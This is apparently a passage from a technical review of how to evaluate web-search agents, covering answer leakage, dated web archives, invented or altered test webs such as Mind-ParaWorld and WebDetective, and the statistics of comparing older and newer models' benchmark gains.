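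The scores are a second check. Wang and colleagues convert the Brier score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 50 for a constant 50% forecast and 100 for a perfect forecaster. The table shows three of the eight models.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
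| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |

Pages captured before July 1 can't reveal what happened afterwards, so if leaks helped, models should score higher with the screened web than with the archive. No model scored more than 1.5 points higher, and part of that lead must come from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. By comparison, Exa's leaky results improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.224 to 0.080, a gain of 19 points on the same index. The questions were different, but the difference between 1.5 and 19 points is large enough to suggest that the screening removed most of the leakage.

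Ranking bias may remain in the web half, because present-day Google search still selects and ranks the candidates. The comparison of scores suggests that this bias also had little effect on these forecasts.

### Recording the searches themselves

A tester can avoid both leaks and ranking bias by saving a search engine's results on the day it returns them. Tao and colleagues did this for 150 questions, repeating the searches every two days with four search services, and saved about 131,000 results. Agents later read the saved results in order. Each saved search preserves the pages, the extracts and the search engine's selection of results.

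This method is weak for testing search agents because someone has to choose the queries in advance. In ForecastGym, a separate language model wrote them, and the agents being tested only read the results. When the agents did much worse than the prediction market, the most common cause was that the recorded results lacked a public fact, often because only another search service had returned it or because nobody had searched for it. Such a recording can test how well an agent uses evidence, but not whether it would have searched better.

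A cache lets agents write their own queries, but only some of those queries will match a stored response. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes a cache used to speed up the training of a search agent for text and images. The software returns a stored response when a request exactly matches an earlier one and otherwise searches the live web. So "lighthouse keeper seabird book" might be in the cache while "seabird book by lighthouse keeper" is not. If a tester turned off live search to keep the test repeatable, the second query would return nothing. This would be unfair to newer agents, because the stored queries come from older agents and a better searcher is likely to write different queries.

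The choice of search service also matters. About four in five of the addresses that Tao and colleagues collected were each returned by only one of the four services, so a recording from one service captures only part of what an agent could find on the web. Changing the service moved Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models they compared.

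### Coverage, cost and permission

| Method | What the agent can search | Leakage | Reported cost | Same results next year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date filter | Whatever the search engine covers | Answer exposed for 41% to 92% of questions | Ordinary search fees | No |
| Archive captured before the date | 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles in FABENCH | None, if the capture dates are right | Not given | Yes |
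| Screened live web | Live pages that pass the review | 0.5% of pages in a repeat review | About $1,200 for reviews in all FABENCH runs | Not exactly |
| Recorded searches | Results of queries chosen in advance | None from after the recording | About $130 for 14,377 requests | Yes |

The archive gives the strongest guarantee against later information but misses many company, regulator and industry pages. In technology, health and culture, searching the archive alone improved forecasts by an average of about 1.7 to 3.5 points, and adding the screened web raised the average improvement to between 4.0 and 6.3 points.

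Coverage would be a much bigger problem for BrowseComp. FABENCH's news captures begin in September 2025, so they probably don't include the history society's list of lighthouse keepers. A general crawl like those Coelho and colleagues used would be a better starting point.

Sharing an archive can also be difficult, because the pages belong to other people. Wang and colleagues say that anyone redistributing them needs to consider attribution, licensing and privacy. They plan to release lists of the news captures and Wikipedia versions, and code that rebuilds the archive from them. This avoids handing out copies of the articles, but the rebuilt archive will be incomplete if the original crawl later removes some articles. Tao and colleagues say that Prophet Arena, another forecasting project, leaves the page text out of the data it shares, so outsiders can't repeat its tests exactly.

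Websites can also instruct services not to store a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested how AI services respond to such instructions. xAI's service reused stored copies regardless of the instruction. Anthropic's did the same until October 17, when it began to obey the instruction that forbids storage. These instructions don't determine whether a benchmark builder may legally keep and share a page.

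### The archive can't control what the model remembers

A dated archive limits what an agent can retrieve, but a model trained after that date may already know what happened next. For a forecasting test, the dates must therefore fall in this order:

training cut-off < archive date < outcome

Stated cut-offs are not exact enough to guarantee this. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cut-off was October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It reported no meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, though this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months, or using the model's release date as the latest possible cut-off.

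Tao and colleagues follow the stricter rule of ranking only models released before their questions opened. Most of FABENCH's models came out after July 1, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cut-off of June 2026, which leaves almost no gap before that date. Wang and colleagues ran every model without search to check whether it remembered the outcomes. The best scored 55.0, only five points above a constant 50% forecast, so the models probably didn't know many of the outcomes.

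An agent that knows the date of the test can also infer something about the answer from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an agent that knows it is being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes" without any evidence, because that answer could not have been confirmed yet. OpenAI's Codex, one of the programs that ran FABENCH's agents, includes the current date in the model's instructions.

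For an ordinary search question, a cut-off before the archive date is not enough, because the model may already know older facts such as the keeper's book and brother. The question must also depend on a fact that became public after the model's cut-off but before the archive date:

training cut-off < fact becomes public < archive date

*LiveBrowseComp*'s questions met the first half of this condition for the models it tested. If someone had also archived the web at the end of the benchmark's 90-day window, testers could repeat those runs exactly. Testing models with later cut-offs would still require newer questions and a newer archive.

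## Can an invented or altered web replace the real one?

Recent questions and a dated archive prevent models from answering from memory only until newer models have trained on the same facts. Inventing the facts avoids this problem. If a lighthouse keeper, his book and his brother exist only inside the test, no model can have learned about them from ordinary web pages, and a tester can reuse the same facts years later. The builders still have to keep the invented material out of training data or generate new material for each edition.

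### Mind-ParaWorld

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, describe a benchmark called Mind-ParaWorld, which they designed to avoid fact drift, difficulty collapse and reliance on memory. It uses a different language model for each of three jobs:

1. **Writing the questions.** The researchers drew 500 pairs of real names, each from a single field, such as two footballers or two camera brands. A model invented future scenarios about each pair and wrote four questions of increasing difficulty, which made 2,000 questions.
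2. **Fixing the facts.** A second model listed the atomic facts for each question, the smallest pieces of information that the answer depends on. It gave each fact a value and worked out the answer from them. Some facts are rules, such as which matches count.
3. **Simulating the search engine.** During the test, a third model receives the question, its atomic facts and the agent's query. It writes four search results, each with a title, an extract and a date, which must not contradict the facts.

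One question is about the 2027–28 Premier League season. It asks which of two ratios is higher: the fouls Bruno Guimarães suffered divided by his key passes, or Rúben Dias's interceptions divided by the fouls he committed. What the agent gets back depends on how it searches:

| Type of query | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, and matches a fact | Dias's interceptions in 2027–28 | At least one result gives the number |
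| Narrow, but matches no fact | Dias's yellow cards in 2027–28 | Background on the topic |
| Broad | Which player has the higher ratio? | Vague commentary and speculation |

In the paper's example, the agent made four narrow searches. It found 90 fouls suffered and 75 key passes for Guimarães, a ratio of 1.20, and 27 interceptions and 15 fouls committed for Dias, a ratio of 1.80. It correctly answered Dias. A single search for the whole comparison would have returned no numbers.

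Before the test, Gemini 3 Pro checked the 2,000 questions for contradictions and implausible details, such as unrealistic travel times. It then answered each question from the full list of facts. The researchers compared its answer with the reference answer and repeated this second check three times. The checks removed 392 questions and left 1,608, of which 421 depend on 11 or more facts.

### What limits agents when memory can't help?

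Chen, Shen and colleagues ran the questions in three settings. In the first, the model received all the facts and could not search. In the second, it had to search, with instructions that each query should cover one subject and one attribute. In the third, it searched without this advice. The last column of the table shows the average share of a question's facts that the model found in the third setting.

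| Model | All facts supplied | Search with advice | Search without advice | Facts found without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | Not reported | Not reported | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

These models could usually work out the answer once they had the facts, so most of their failures came from searching. Many agents stopped searching too early. Without advice, Qwen3-32B made about two searches per question, even when the question depended on 11 or more facts and each search could match only one.

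Longer searches helped less than they could have because the agents' queries did not improve. In MiniMax M2.1's longest runs, 23% of first searches found a fact, but the overall success rate fell to about 13% after 28 searches.

MindWatcher's lead needs some caution because the same team developed it, and its training may suit this kind of test.

Inventing the facts also doesn't prevent guessing. GPT-5 found 19.2% of the facts on average, so it can't have found all of them for more than 19.2% of the questions. It still answered 33.2% correctly, so at least 14 points of its score came from questions where it lacked at least one fact. It may not have needed every fact, but some questions, like the one about Guimarães and Dias, have only two possible answers, and a guess is right half the time.

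The paper doesn't report a test without search, which would show how much guessing contributes. The nearest substitute is Youtu Agent 7B, which almost never searched in the second setting and scored 4% to 5%, though a stronger model might guess better.

### WebDetective

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps real facts but alters the pages. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions and a controlled copy of Wikipedia. One question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The reference path goes from Kane's page to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes. The software hides each name until the agent has opened the page before it in the chain, so the agent can't jump straight to Graham.

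The questions also contain no hints. Song and colleagues argue that the clues in a BrowseComp question turn the task into filtering candidates. Their own question about Kane Cornes doesn't indicate that his brother or his brother's stepmother matters.

The researchers made the questions by taking simple ones from Wikipedia, removing the direct link between subject and answer, and finding the shortest remaining route between them. They kept a question only if Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed when any one piece was missing. People then reviewed about 450 questions and kept 200.

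WebDetective scores three abilities separately:

- **Finding enough evidence:** the share of questions for which the agent had every necessary fact, either from pages it opened or from memory.
- **Combining it:** whether the agent answered correctly when it had enough evidence.
- **Declining to answer:** whether it declined when evidence was missing, and only then.

The second and third are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For refusals, precision is the share that were justified, and recall is the share of questions with missing evidence that the agent refused to answer. The table shows five of the 25 models tested.

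| Model | Had enough evidence | Combining (F1) | Declining (F1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 48.5 | 28.6 | 44.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5% | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5% |

Two hundred questions are too few to rank the top three models with confidence. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number correctly, but Grok 4 was clearly much better at declining to answer when it lacked evidence.

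GPT-5 had enough evidence to answer 79.0% of the questions but answered 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 28.5% of the questions despite having enough evidence. Song and colleagues conclude that combining evidence is a bigger problem than finding it, but the Mind-ParaWorld results suggest the opposite.

Part of the disagreement comes from how WebDetective measures evidence. If an agent never opened Kane's page, WebDetective tested its memory by asking it to complete the sentence "Kane Cornes has brother". But this prompt reveals that the brother matters, which the agent was supposed to discover for itself. So some failures counted as poor combining of evidence may be failures to find the path. Mind-ParaWorld's questions, by contrast, usually name the quantities to look for.

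WebDetective also can't rule out answers from memory, since its facts are real and only one model screened the questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had enough evidence for 16% of the questions but answered 24% correctly. Newer models may have memorized more of the answers.

### One set of facts with two sets of names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, argue that a poor score on invented facts alone is ambiguous. The question may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally uses. To separate these explanations, they wrote the same documents twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. In the invented version, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each version has about 6,300 documents and 1,200 matching questions. The difference in scores measures how much familiar names help:

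Knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without documents, the six models had F1 scores, which give partial credit for matching words, of about 20 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one. A single round of retrieval raised both scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between retrieval and reasoning, the gap was smaller than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5 mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

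When the researchers gave the models all the right documents along with some distractors, the models did about as well on the invented version as on the real one, or better. The remaining gap therefore came mainly from retrieval, which found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. The retriever used a language model to index the documents, so unfamiliar names may have made the search tool worse as well as the agent. A low score on an invented web could partly reflect the weaker search tool.

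Training can change the gap. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search among template-written articles about fictional people. For Qwen2.5-3B, this training cut the gap on SynthWorlds from 8 points to zero, while training on real Wikipedia questions widened it to 11. For Phi-4-mini, however, the gap grew slightly after the fictional training, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

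### Are invented pages too tidy?

Real search results include outdated, copied and false pages. Mind-ParaWorld's search results never contradict its facts, and the agent sees only short extracts because it has no tool for opening pages. Mind-ParaWorld therefore doesn't test whether an agent can choose between conflicting sources or find a detail in a long document. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created web-style documents about fictional events for *FictionalQA* and report that realistic ones are hard to make.

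Builders of an invented web can deliberately include conflicting information. For *Synthetic Web* (2026), Shah and Ozgur had GPT-5 generate 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, 43% of them with low credibility. They asked 587 questions that each need evidence from several articles. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results.

| | Normal results | One false article at the top |
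|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 made about 6.5 tool calls per question in both conditions, so the conflict hardly made it search more. The human figures come from a small sample, and newer models may be misled less often by the false article. Still, the invented web was useful because the researchers knew which claims were false and could change one search result while keeping everything else the same. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) similarly uses 1,000 tiny worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents, to study the effect of result order.

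Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that their articles may be more uniform in style than real ones, and they describe their benchmark as a complement to tests on the real web. *ReSeek* (2025) instead mixes invented documents into a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Its questions come from existing benchmarks with the names changed (Taylor Swift becomes Lila Starling, for example). An agent has to find the invented pages among millions of real ones.

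Some builders of invented webs remove difficulty on purpose. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) created about 3,600 fictional documents and tried 15 queries for each link between two of them. They kept a link only if at least five of its queries found the target page. This makes training more reliable because every question has a findable answer, but it also removes the hard-to-find pages that BrowseComp's writers wanted.

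### Who decides what counts as a good query?

Mind-ParaWorld rewards agents for breaking a question into small searches. Chen, Shen and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent couldn't succeed by pasting in the whole question and finding a page with the answer. But a real search engine often handles a broad query well, especially if someone has already published the comparison the question asks for. An agent that searches sensibly on the live web could therefore score badly on the benchmark until it learns the rule.

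Advice explaining the rule raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score by nearly 12 points and MindWatcher's by about six. Even with this advice, all the models scored far lower than when they were given the facts, so unfamiliarity with the rule explains only part of their difficulty.

A failed run from the paper shows another problem. The agent had to find basketball player De'Aaron Fox's shooting percentages close to the basket against the New York Knicks in 2026–27, with Knicks center Mitchell Robinson on and off the court. It searched four times for Fox's shooting figures but never included Robinson in the query. According to one of the simulated results, only teams had access to data this detailed. The agent then estimated a difference of 15 to 20 percentage points, while the reference answer gives exact percentages and a difference of 19.9.

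A more specific query might have returned the figures. But on the real web, a credible report that the data were private would be a good reason to stop looking. The simulator wrote this report as filler to avoid revealing a number, so the benchmark penalized the agent for relying on its search results.

### Real names and simulator mistakes

Real names make Mind-ParaWorld's questions more natural, but the invented facts can conflict with a model's training data. In the Fox example, one result has Tom Thibodeau coaching the Knicks in 2026–27, although the team dismissed him in 2025. As in an altered-fact test, a model trained on news of the dismissal might reasonably treat that page as unreliable.

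The researchers respond that the important facts are set in the future, after every tested model's training cut-off. This protection weakens as those dates arrive. The 2026–27 season has already begun, and later models will learn real statistics that differ from the invented ones. That knowledge could help them only by luck, but it might lower the score of a model that relies on its memory over the search results. Fully invented names avoid this conflict, but Gu and colleagues found that retrieval was weaker with them.

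The simulator can also make mistakes. Qwen3-235B writes Mind-ParaWorld's search results and judges the final answers. To write the results, it must decide whether each query is narrow enough and which fact it matches, and an error there could hide evidence from an agent that searched well. Gemini checked the questions and facts, and the questions seem mostly sound, since Qwen3-32B answered 91% correctly when it had all the facts. But the paper gives no error rate for the search results.

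Because the simulator writes new results for each query, two agents can also send the same query and see different text. Stored articles like Shah and Ozgur's avoid this variation, but outsiders can't repeat their test exactly because Shah and Ozgur have not released the full collection. They withheld it because others could use the same method to mass-produce misinformation.

### Do rankings carry over to the live web?

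Chen, Shen and colleagues don't compare their ranking with one from the live web, and neither do Shah and Ozgur. Even two controlled tests can disagree. Five models have scores on both Mind-ParaWorld and WebDetective, though the exact versions may differ:

| Model | Mind-ParaWorld, without advice | WebDetective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.2% | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7% | 23.5% to 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 17.5% |
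| Tongyi DeepResearch | 7.4% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 28.5% |

GPT-5 ranks first on both WebDetective and Mind-ParaWorld, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second on WebDetective and last on Mind-ParaWorld, where it made only 1.4 searches per question. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.3, but five models are too few for that figure to mean much.

Training experiments give indirect evidence that invented and real webs require some of the same skills. Training among fictional people raised the average F1 score of Kabra and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B from 25.5 to 48.4 on six question sets, five of them about real facts. Zhang, He and colleagues report that a model trained in SearchGym beat ASearcher, an agent trained on the live web, by an average relative margin of 10.6% across nine benchmarks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) also describes training search agents in fictional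 worlds where a language model invents every result. As with training on a frozen crawl, these gains don't show that an invented benchmark would rank agents correctly.

Kabra and colleagues also found that training was less useful when questions described people by several attributes, much as BrowseComp does. Agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool instead of breaking it down, because a rare attribute often led straight to the right page. An agent could use the same shortcut to get a high score on a benchmark that uses an invented web, but the shortcut would be less likely to work among the billions of pages on the live web.

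## How can one tell whether a newer model searches better?

When a company releases a new model, it usually compares the model's score with its predecessor's. If the BrowseComp score rises by ten points, the new model may search better, know more of the answers, or have run with better tools. A tester can separate some of these causes by giving both models a second set of questions about facts that neither could have learned in training.

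### Comparing two gains

The tester runs an older and a newer model on an old question set, such as BrowseComp, and on a recent set whose facts became public after both models' training cut-offs. All four runs use the same tools, limits and judge, and take place in the same week.

Gain on a set = newer model's score − older model's score

Familiarity estimate = gain on the old set − gain on the recent set

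Suppose the newer model gains ten points on the old set and six on the recent one. Six points count as better searching and reasoning, and the other four count as familiarity with the data, which includes leaked answers, tuning to the old test, and general knowledge.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The two sets are equally difficult, in the sense that an agent needs the same skills for both.
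- Points mean the same on both sets, so an equal improvement in searching would raise both scores by the same amount.
- Neither model knows the recent answers or can find leaked copies of them.

The first assumption is hard to check. If a newer model is better at reasoning through long lists of old clues, it will gain more on BrowseComp, and the formula will count that skill as familiarity.

### Three pairs of models

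*LiveBrowseComp* tested an older and a newer model from each of three companies. Its scores are averages over four tries.

| Models | Gain on BrowseComp | Gain on LiveBrowseComp | Familiarity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4-Pro | 10.0 points | 0.7 points | 9.3 points |
| GLM 5.0 to 5.1 | 9.0 points | 5.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |

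At face value, familiarity accounts for 93% of DeepSeek's gain on BrowseComp, 40% of GLM's and a third of Kimi's.

The DeepSeek result is the most striking but also the least reliable, because V3.2's BrowseComp score may come from DeepSeek's own tests, run in different software.

Scores without search are a rough check on the familiarity estimates for the other two pairs. On BrowseComp-Plus, the newer GLM model's pass@4 without search was 2.0 points higher than the older one's, and the newer Kimi model's was 5.8 points higher. If the estimates mainly measured knowledge of the answers, Kimi's should be larger than GLM's, but it is smaller. The differences are small enough that chance could explain this ordering.

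### How large are the errors?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions its writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n questions with right-or-wrong answers:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GLM 5.1 scored 33.9% on 335 questions, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 3.6 points for the two GLM models. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 7.0 points, so a gain of 5.4 points could be due to chance.

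This calculation assumes one try per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging several tries reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that many benchmarks fit a statistical model in which each kind of noise makes up half of the variance in a language model's score. Under that statistical model, averaging four tries per question would reduce the 7.0-point margin to about 5.5 points.

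The tester can reduce it further by comparing the models question by question. If the lighthouse question is hard for both, its difficulty affects both scores and says little about which model is better. Miller's formula for this paired comparison is

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. Finding the real correlation requires each model's result on every question. The table assumes that it is 0.6 and that the models ran on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions. All figures are in points.

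| Models | Gain on LiveBrowseComp | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired | Familiarity estimate | Margin, unpaired | Margin, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| GLM | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Kimi | 1.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

GLM's gain on the recent questions is just inside the unpaired margin but well outside the paired one. A paired comparison would therefore probably show that GLM 5.1 does better than GLM 5.0 on recent questions, while the gains of the other two model pairs would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

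Only DeepSeek's familiarity estimate exceeds its margin of error, and DeepSeek's BrowseComp score is doubtful. These estimates have wider margins than a single gain does because they combine the errors from both question sets.

#### How many questions are enough?

A test can easily miss a real effect that is only slightly larger than the test's margin of error. Miller calculates that, under fairly favorable assumptions, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time. With LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions and paired results, the familiarity effect would have to be about 5.7 points to be detected as often. Doubling the recent questions to 670 would lower this only to about 4.5 points, partly because the old set has its own margin of error.

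Even these margins may be too narrow. Miller shows that related questions, such as several about the same passage, carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In one reading test, allowing for this tripled the standard error. LiveBrowseComp's questions may be related if the same person wrote several of them or several came from the same database. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the true margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide, and GLM's gain could again be chance.

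Picking out the largest difference in a long results table can also mislead readers. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about three pairs would differ by more than the 95% margin. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends analyzing all the models together, pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

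### Is a point worth the same on both sets?

Researchers who study search engines have a similar problem when they compare systems tested on different dates, because the pages and queries change between tests. One solution is to compare each system with a simple baseline tested on the same pages and queries.

*Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) used BM25 as the baseline. Between June and September 2022, the score of a newer retriever called ColBERT rose from 0.276 to 0.297, but BM25's rose from 0.269 to 0.306, so ColBERT went from slightly ahead to slightly behind. With only 124 queries, this reversal may be due to chance, but it shows why a rising score alone is weak evidence of a better system.

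Keller and colleagues compare leads in two ways. The effect ratio divides the later lead by the earlier one, so 1 means that the system kept its whole lead. Relative improvement divides each lead by the baseline's score at the time. The same measures work for the three pairs of models, with the older model as the baseline and the two question sets in place of the two dates:

| Models | Effect ratio | Relative gain, BrowseComp | Relative gain, LiveBrowseComp |
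|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.07 | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| GLM | 0.60 | 15.3% | 18.9% |
| Kimi | 0.67 | 3.0% | 3.9% |

GLM 5.1 gained fewer points on the recent questions than on BrowseComp, but its relative gain was slightly larger on the recent questions because it started from a much lower score on them. Except for DeepSeek, whether the familiarity estimate is positive or negative therefore depends on whether gains are measured in points or relative to the starting score.

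Relative gains would be the better measure if many recent questions were impossible for both models. Suppose the search service had the necessary pages for every BrowseComp question but for only 60% of the recent questions in LiveBrowseComp. An improvement that added 9.0 points on BrowseComp would then add only 5.4 on LiveBrowseComp, which is what GLM gained, even if familiarity played no part. The 60% is invented, but search services do cover new facts less well.

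Effect ratios are also unreliable when the first gain is small. Kimi's ratio of 0.67 comes from dividing 1.2 points by 1.8, and neither gain is clearly different from zero.

### What happened to search engines over five months

LongEval is a series of research competitions that test how search systems perform as their data change. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with 19 teams. For the web task, the French search engine Qwant supplied monthly collections of pages and queries. Teams could build their systems using data from June 2022 to February 2023. The systems then had to search the collections from March to August 2023 without retraining.

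The organizers used Qwant users' clicks to estimate which pages were relevant. The measure in the table, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first ten results. The last column gives the effect ratio as a percentage.

| System | Uses clicks from earlier months | March | August | Lead over BM25 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-boost baseline | Yes | 0.529 | 0.374 | 48% |
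| Relevance-feedback baseline | Yes | 0.436 | 0.320 | 43% |
| RISE | No | 0.487 | 0.381 | 63% |
| 3DS2A, with reranking | No | 0.402 | 0.337 | 68% |
| BM25 | No | 0.282 | 0.254 | |

The two systems that use old clicks resemble a model that knows part of a test's subject matter. They did well at first but lost more than half of their lead over BM25 in five months. The other two kept nearly two-thirds or more of theirs, and RISE overtook the query-boost system. These are only four of the 45 entries, and the competition did not test why leads shrank. However, the query-boost system looked stable on another measure, which adjusts each query for how well all the systems did on it.

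Most systems stayed in the same order. Cancellieri and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.93 between March and May and 0.89 between March and August. If there are no ties, 0.89 means about 95% of pairs of systems kept their order. So scores can fall a lot without changing the ranking much.

System rankings were less stable in LongEval's other task, searching scientific papers. Tau was 0.50 between collections about two months apart, so about a quarter of system pairs changed order. The first collection had 99 test queries, and this small number may explain part of the difference. These were also conventional search systems, and an agent that can try another query might be less sensitive to changes in the collection.

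Whether scores rise or fall also depends on the dates tested. Average scores rose over time in the 2023 edition of LongEval, fell in 2024, and fell slightly in 2025. A developer who compares a new system's score with one from an earlier month could therefore mistake a change in the data for progress, or miss real progress.

### Keeping the tools the same

A new model often comes with a new search service, a larger page budget or better software, any of which can raise its score.

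Differences in search tools can distort a comparison between models. On Chen and colleagues' fixed corpus, GPT-5 led o3 by 6.6 points when both used BM25, and by the same amount when both used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the better retriever. If only GPT-5 had used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, its lead would have been 20.8 points. If only o3 had used it, GPT-5 would have been 7.6 points behind.

Even when two models share a retriever, the gap between their scores can depend on which retriever they use. The difference between GPT-4.1 and o3 was 34.7 points with BM25 and 28.1 with the better retriever. A tester should therefore repeat an important comparison with at least two search tools.

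The page budget limits how many pages an agent can open and how much of each it can read. Under Chen and colleagues' usual limit of 512 tokens per document, the answers to 13.5% of the questions did not appear in the readable part of any gold document. A newer agent that can open whole pages has an advantage on those questions even if it searches no better.

A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs many commercial agents use context management, which means summarizing or removing earlier results to make room for more searches. *LiveBrowseComp* did not use context management, and told a model to answer once it had reached 256,000 tokens or 250 steps. A company's score for a new model with context management is therefore not comparable with an older model's score without it.

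Comparisons of software can mislead when the model runs at different effort settings. In EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Sol completed 39.0% of tasks in the Codex software at high effort and 32.5% in Qwen Code at medium effort. At medium effort in both, Qwen Code was ahead, with 32.5% against 28.6%. That difference is only three of the 77 tasks, so it doesn't show that Qwen Code is better, but the original comparison doesn't show that Codex is better either.

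The judge can also change between tests. Huang and colleagues graded the same 50 saved runs with three versions of their judging method and got average scores of 50%, 61% and 67%. Their tasks leave much more room for disagreement than BrowseComp's short answers, so a new judge would probably change a BrowseComp score less. Testers who save both models' answers can easily regrade them with the same judge.

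Even when both models use the same fixed corpus and retriever, the tester has to match the page budget, context management, effort and judge. Old questions may still be familiar to a model when the corpus is fixed. To compare gains on old and recent questions using only stored pages, someone would have to build a second corpus for the recent questions, with a similar mix of evidence and distractors.

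### Running the older model again

Published scores for two models often come from runs many months apart, during which the web has changed. By running the older model again today, a tester can divide the published gain into two parts:

Published gain = (newer model today − older model today) + (older model today − older model then)

Suppose an older model scored 60% in January and a newer one scores 72% in December. If the older model scores 64% when rerun in December with the same software, four of the 12 points come from changes in the web or the search service, and the other eight come from the change of model. The four points might reflect leaked answers or new pages that put all the clues together. If the older model scored 57% in the rerun, the newer model's lead would be 15 points, not the published 12.

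Some of the eight points may still come from familiarity, because the newer model may know more of the answers. It may also be better at finding leaked copies. Rerunning the older model shows how changes to the web affected that model, but they may have affected the newer one differently. To measure that, the tester would need to run the newer model on an archive of the web from last January.

Chance affects these reruns as well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that when an agent repeated the same test, its overall score varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two single runs of an unchanged agent could differ by four points, as much as the web's effect in the example. The paper calculates that detecting a two-point difference between agents 80% of the time takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference takes 36.

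Those numbers cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, which is enough to tell whether the older model's score on BrowseComp has changed. But showing that one model searches better in general also requires accounting for the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which extra runs can't reduce.

A tester could keep one open-weight model and its software unchanged and run them several times each quarter, much as LongEval uses BM25. A lasting rise or fall in the average score would then have to come from the web or the search service. Open-weight models are best for this because companies can change or withdraw commercial ones. Huang and colleagues found no systematic decline when they reran agents after 30 days, but that is too short to show what happens over a year.

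### Which test answers which doubt?

| Suspicion about a gain | Test | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The newer model knows more of the answers | Compare the gains on old and recent questions, and run both models without search | Whether better searching would raise both scores equally |
| The gain is chance | Compare results question by question, with several tries | Whether an unfair set-up favored one model in every try |
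| The web became easier or harder | Run the older model again in the same week | How the newer model would have done on the earlier web |
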